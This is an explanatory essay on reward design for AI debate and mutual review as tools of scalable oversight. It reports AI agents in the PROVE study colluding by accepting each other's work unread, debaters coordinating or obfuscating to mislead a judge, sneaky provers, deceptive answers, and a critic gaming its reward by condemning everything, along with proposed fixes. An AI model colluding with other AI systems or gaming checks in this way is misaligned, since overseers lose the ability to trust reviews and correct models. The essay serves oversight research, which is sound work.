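The rewards in this table don't depend on whether the painting is genuine, so Alice should say whatever she expects Bob to say. If forgeries are rare, she should expect him to say "genuine". The advisers in Jiang and colleagues' study fell into agreement traps even without a reward for agreeing.

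The third option pays both of them if the curator reaches the right conclusion:

| Curator concludes | Painting is a forgery | Painting is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| "Forgery" | 1 each | 0 each |
| "Genuine" | 0 each | 1 each |

Developers would want to use this reward, but whoever assigns it has to know which column applies. If the curator uses her own verdict to decide, the reward becomes the same as the first one. Rewarding debaters for how certain she becomes doesn't help, because a false report can also make her certain. Developers can still use this reward on questions with known answers and hope that the behaviour carries over to other questions.

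### How collusion can arise without a plan

Two AI systems can learn to stop checking each other even when their reward is based on the truth. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two AI agents each complete a task and then review the other's work, over ten rounds. An agent may accept the other's work only after reading its complete log. The logs run to thousands of characters, but the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so the rule always requires them to reject.

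After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth, and each match earns both of them ten points. The work is correct about 87% of the time, so an agent that accepts work without reading it earns 8.7 points on average from its verdict, while one that follows the rule and rejects work when the raw log is missing earns 1.3. After a few rounds, one agent wrote in its private notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing," and began to accept. Both agents accepted unread work in 65% of rounds.

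Most of that work was correct, so the harm lies in the lost check and not in the verdicts themselves. A fine for accepting bad work could restore the check, but the fine would have to grow as the agents improve. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong rejection costs 1, and accepting bad work costs 1 + *λ*. If the work is correct with probability *p*, blind acceptance pays unless

*λ* ≥ (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

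The extra penalty has to be about 11 points when the work is correct 87% of the time, and 196 points when it is correct 99% of the time.

Luo and colleagues instead based rewards on evidence. During training, an agent always lost a point for accepting work without its log and lost nothing for rejecting it. An agent that had received the log gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. Collusion fell from 65% of rounds to 1%, with no detectable loss of skill at the tasks. Once the log arrived, agents still accepted work as often as before.

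Software could compare text to check whether a log had arrived. A debate format could check quotations the same way, but comparing text doesn't show whether an argument about paint chemistry is sound.

### What a zero-sum reward prevents

Under a zero-sum reward, Alice and Bob can't both gain from misleading the curator. Suppose the winner gets +1 point and the loser gets −1. If both call the painting genuine, each averages zero. If Bob instead explains the chemistry and convinces her 60% of the time, he averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. Bob therefore gains by betraying Alice, even though the curator is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If he could convince her only 40% of the time, he would do better to keep quiet.

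Repeated debates don't change this. In many repeated games, players can gain by trading favours, for example by overlooking each other's mistakes in turn, but Irving and colleagues point out that memory of past debates gives zero-sum players no such advantage. Their combined payoff over a hundred debates is still zero, so there is no surplus to share.

In a talk called *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic and New York University, was asked whether peer review would be a better model than debate. In peer review, a scientist defends a claim they believe, and a reviewer tests it without having to argue for the opposite. Bowman answered that this works because people usually believe what they argue for, but that this shouldn't be assumed of a language model. He compared debate to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

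But a zero-sum rule sets only the rewards inside the debate. If two models shared an outside aim, such as getting a flawed program past review, each might accept a poor score to achieve it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists this as a limitation of its debate experiments, which assume that both debaters will faithfully oppose each other. Copies of one model could coordinate especially easily, because each can predict what the other will do without communicating.

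Copies do have the advantage of being equally strong. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

### When both debaters miss the same mistake

No reward can make Bob expose an error he doesn't see. Suppose Alice is wrong about ten questions in a hundred. If Bob is wrong equally often but independently, he will share about one of her errors. If he instead shares eight of them, the zero-sum reward can get him to expose at most the other two.

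Several studies suggest that different models often make the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more alike as models become more capable, after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces.

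*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models on legal questions, gives a more hopeful picture of debate between different models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote could not pick out that answer when only a minority gave it.

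These studies compare answers, but a model may be able to spot a mistake in someone else's work that it would have made itself. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, every critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them. Shared errors therefore limit what opposition can achieve, but probably less than the correlations suggest.

### A rule that pays nothing for agreement

Elasky and colleagues let both debaters win or both lose, and they have proposed a mixed-sum reward for training models this way. If the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, neither earns anything, unless both are wrong, in which case both lose. Without an answer key, the judge has to decide whether they are wrong. With one point at stake, the rule becomes:

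| | Judge accepts the solution | Judge rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Critic agrees | 0 each | −1 each |
| Critic objects | Proposer +1, critic −1 | Proposer −1, critic +1 |

Penalizing failed quibbles would remove one cause of the nitpicking that Kenton and colleagues saw. A debater whose quibbles succeed one time in eight would lose 0.75 points per quibble on average, but would lose nothing by confirming a good solution if the judge accepted it.

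The critic does best by being honest if the judge always accepts what both debaters endorse and sides with the honest party in more than half of all disputes. The debaters' rewards add up to either 0 or −2, so colluding can't raise their total above 0.

The debaters can still avoid a loss together. Once both have endorsed a wrong solution, each loses a point if the judge notices and nothing otherwise, so neither has a reason to point out the mistake. Elasky and Nakasako found that judges tended to endorse plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong, so the penalty might rarely apply in the cases it is meant for. The rule also gives the proposer a point only when the critic objects unsuccessfully, so the proposer might learn to make correct solutions look wrong.

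### Repairing the zero-sum game

Other proposals keep the debaters opposed but reduce the reward for dishonest criticism. One, from the study in which a Qwen critic learned to condemn every solution, is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. This depends on the judge telling a quibble from a real flaw, because a dishonest proposer will call every critique spurious. Suppose an honest critic wins a point for 90% of its critiques, but the judge wrongly accepts the proposer's claim that the other 10% are spurious. With a penalty of ten points, the critic loses 0.1 points per critique on average and learns to say nothing. With a penalty of one point, it would gain 0.8 points.

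The same researchers suggest simultaneous closing statements, because their critic had learned to save its attack until the proposer could no longer reply. Irving and colleagues had listed simultaneous turns as a way to remove any advantage from speaking first or last, but warned that they might make the game noisier or harder to learn. If only the last turn were simultaneous, the debaters could still reply to each other in earlier turns. But the critic could still save a new accusation for its closing statement, so the judge would have to ignore any claim that first appears there. The researchers don't know whether such fixes will lead to a robust format or to an endless series of further fixes.

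Irving and colleagues also consider replacing the win-or-lose verdict with a score between −1 and 1, where each debater receives the negative of the other's score. Under a win-or-lose verdict, a debater that is certain to lose if it is honest has an incentive to lie. If a lie scores 1 the 30% of the time it works and −1 otherwise, it averages −0.4, which is better than a certain −1. But if losing honestly and narrowly scored −0.2, the debater would do better by being honest. The judge would have to grade how good each case was, which is harder than picking a winner.

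### A judge who may leave the question open

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic and New York University designed a debate format, described in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, in which two debaters defend assigned answers without any fixed structure. The judge considers the whole exchange instead of a single crux, and trains alongside the debaters on questions with known answers. If neither side makes a complete and convincing case, the debate ends undecided.

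Bowman said in his talk that a judge might think one debater had done much better and still give each answer a 50% chance. Each debater's reward depends on the judge's confidence in its answer, so neither gains anything from such a verdict. Bowman would accept many unresolved debates if the resolved ones were reliably right.

Allowing an undecided verdict limits the damage from obfuscated arguments, because a judge who can't tell which side is right gives no answer rather than guessing and being wrong about half the time. But debaters still have an incentive to obfuscate, since a losing debater improves its score by confusing the judge until both sides seem equally likely to be right. The developer could penalize both debaters for an undecided verdict, but this would punish an honest debater for its opponent's obstruction and give both debaters a shared interest in making the judge feel certain.

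Irving and colleagues handled hard questions differently, by letting debaters argue that nobody can settle the question within the debate. The judge rewards this argument only if the debater successfully defends it. Developers would notice if debaters made the argument all the time, but might not notice if they made it too rarely.

The Anthropic researchers trained versions of Claude 2 as debaters and judge, using stories that the judge could not see. Each debater wrote one statement without seeing the other's. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw only the questions stayed at about 67%. The result supports training the judge, but the runs did not test undecided verdicts because the judge had to pick an answer. Accuracy fell sharply when the dishonest debater was the stronger one.

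To train a judge this way, a developer needs questions that have known answers and are similar enough to the real ones. Bowman called it a big open question whether the judge's skill would carry over to harder and less familiar subjects. When someone asked what would happen if both debaters were confidently wrong, he said the judge would have to verify everything, so a successful case would often be close to a proof. A judge who only lacks information might be able to check such a case with enough time, but one who can't follow the steps would have to leave most debates undecided.

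### Helpful and sneaky provers

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to reward a model for being understood without rewarding it for deceiving. In their prover-verifier games, a small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether solutions to math problems are correct. A "helpful" prover earns a reward when the verifier accepts its correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover earns one when the verifier accepts its incorrect solutions. The helpful prover and the verifier cooperate, while the sneaky prover exposes the verifier's weaknesses so that training can correct them.

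Kirchner and colleagues needed known correct answers to train the verifier and to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Elasky and colleagues note that these games are designed to produce reasoning that is easy to check, rather than true conclusions. The games could prepare a judge on problems with known answers, but they don't supply a reward for problems without them.

### Paying for answers that predict other answers

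Peer prediction needs no answer key. Economists developed it to get honest reports from people when nobody could check them, for instance in crowdsourcing. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Alice and Bob answer a question separately. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of Bob's answer before and after reading Alice's. Alice's score is

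log *P*(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log *P*(Bob's answer).

Suppose the expert initially gives Bob's answer a 50% chance. If Alice's answer raises this to 80%, she scores about 0.68, in base-2 logarithms. If she lies and the probability falls to 20%, she scores about −1.32. Unlike a plain reward for agreement, this score is zero if both always say "genuine", because an expert that has learned the pattern already predicts Bob's answer before reading Alice's.

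Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Retraining it with peer-prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well. A weaker expert can even be an advantage, because a strong one can often work out Bob's answer without Alice's help.

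The method measures whether debaters honestly report their own answers, not whether those answers are true. If Alice and Bob share a mistaken belief, they earn as much for reporting it as for reporting a fact. Copies of one model could also coordinate by basing their answers on something irrelevant, such as whether the question has an even number of words, and still predict each other's answers.

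The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that the models and the expert share the same background beliefs, or that there is a large and diverse pool of them. It covers only one participant starting to lie, not a group. When at least half of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave the liars higher scores. A much smaller expert resisted the deception better, though its results were mixed when three of the four lied. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

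These models answered separately and never debated. In a cooperative debate, the developer would need to collect the debaters' answers before they talked, and score those answers. Otherwise Alice could predict Bob's answer simply because they had agreed on it.

### Which designs have been trained?

The designs that developers have trained rely on different things from those that remain proposals:

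| Design | Evidence so far | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for evidence received | Trained, but for mutual checking and not debate | An automatic test of the evidence |
| Judge trained with debaters | Trained on hidden stories | Known answers on similar questions |
| Prover-verifier games | Trained on mathematics | An answer key |
| Peer prediction | Trained on separate answers | Mostly honest models with different errors |
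| Undecided verdicts | People have used them; not part of the Anthropic training runs | A judge who knows when a case is complete |
| Mixed-sum rule | Proposed; only the format has run, with prompts | A judge who notices when both debaters are wrong |
| Penalty for spurious critiques | Proposed | A judge who can tell quibbles from flaws |
| Simultaneous closing statements | Proposed | A judge who ignores new claims at the end |

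The mixed-sum rule comes closest of these to rewarding cooperative debate, so its lack of training results is the most important gap. A first test could use problems with an answer key but base rewards only on the judge's verdicts. It could compare a critic copied from the proposer with one from another developer. One run of the Qwen experiment cost about $250, so a dozen small runs would cost around $3,000, though a larger model could easily cost ten times as much.
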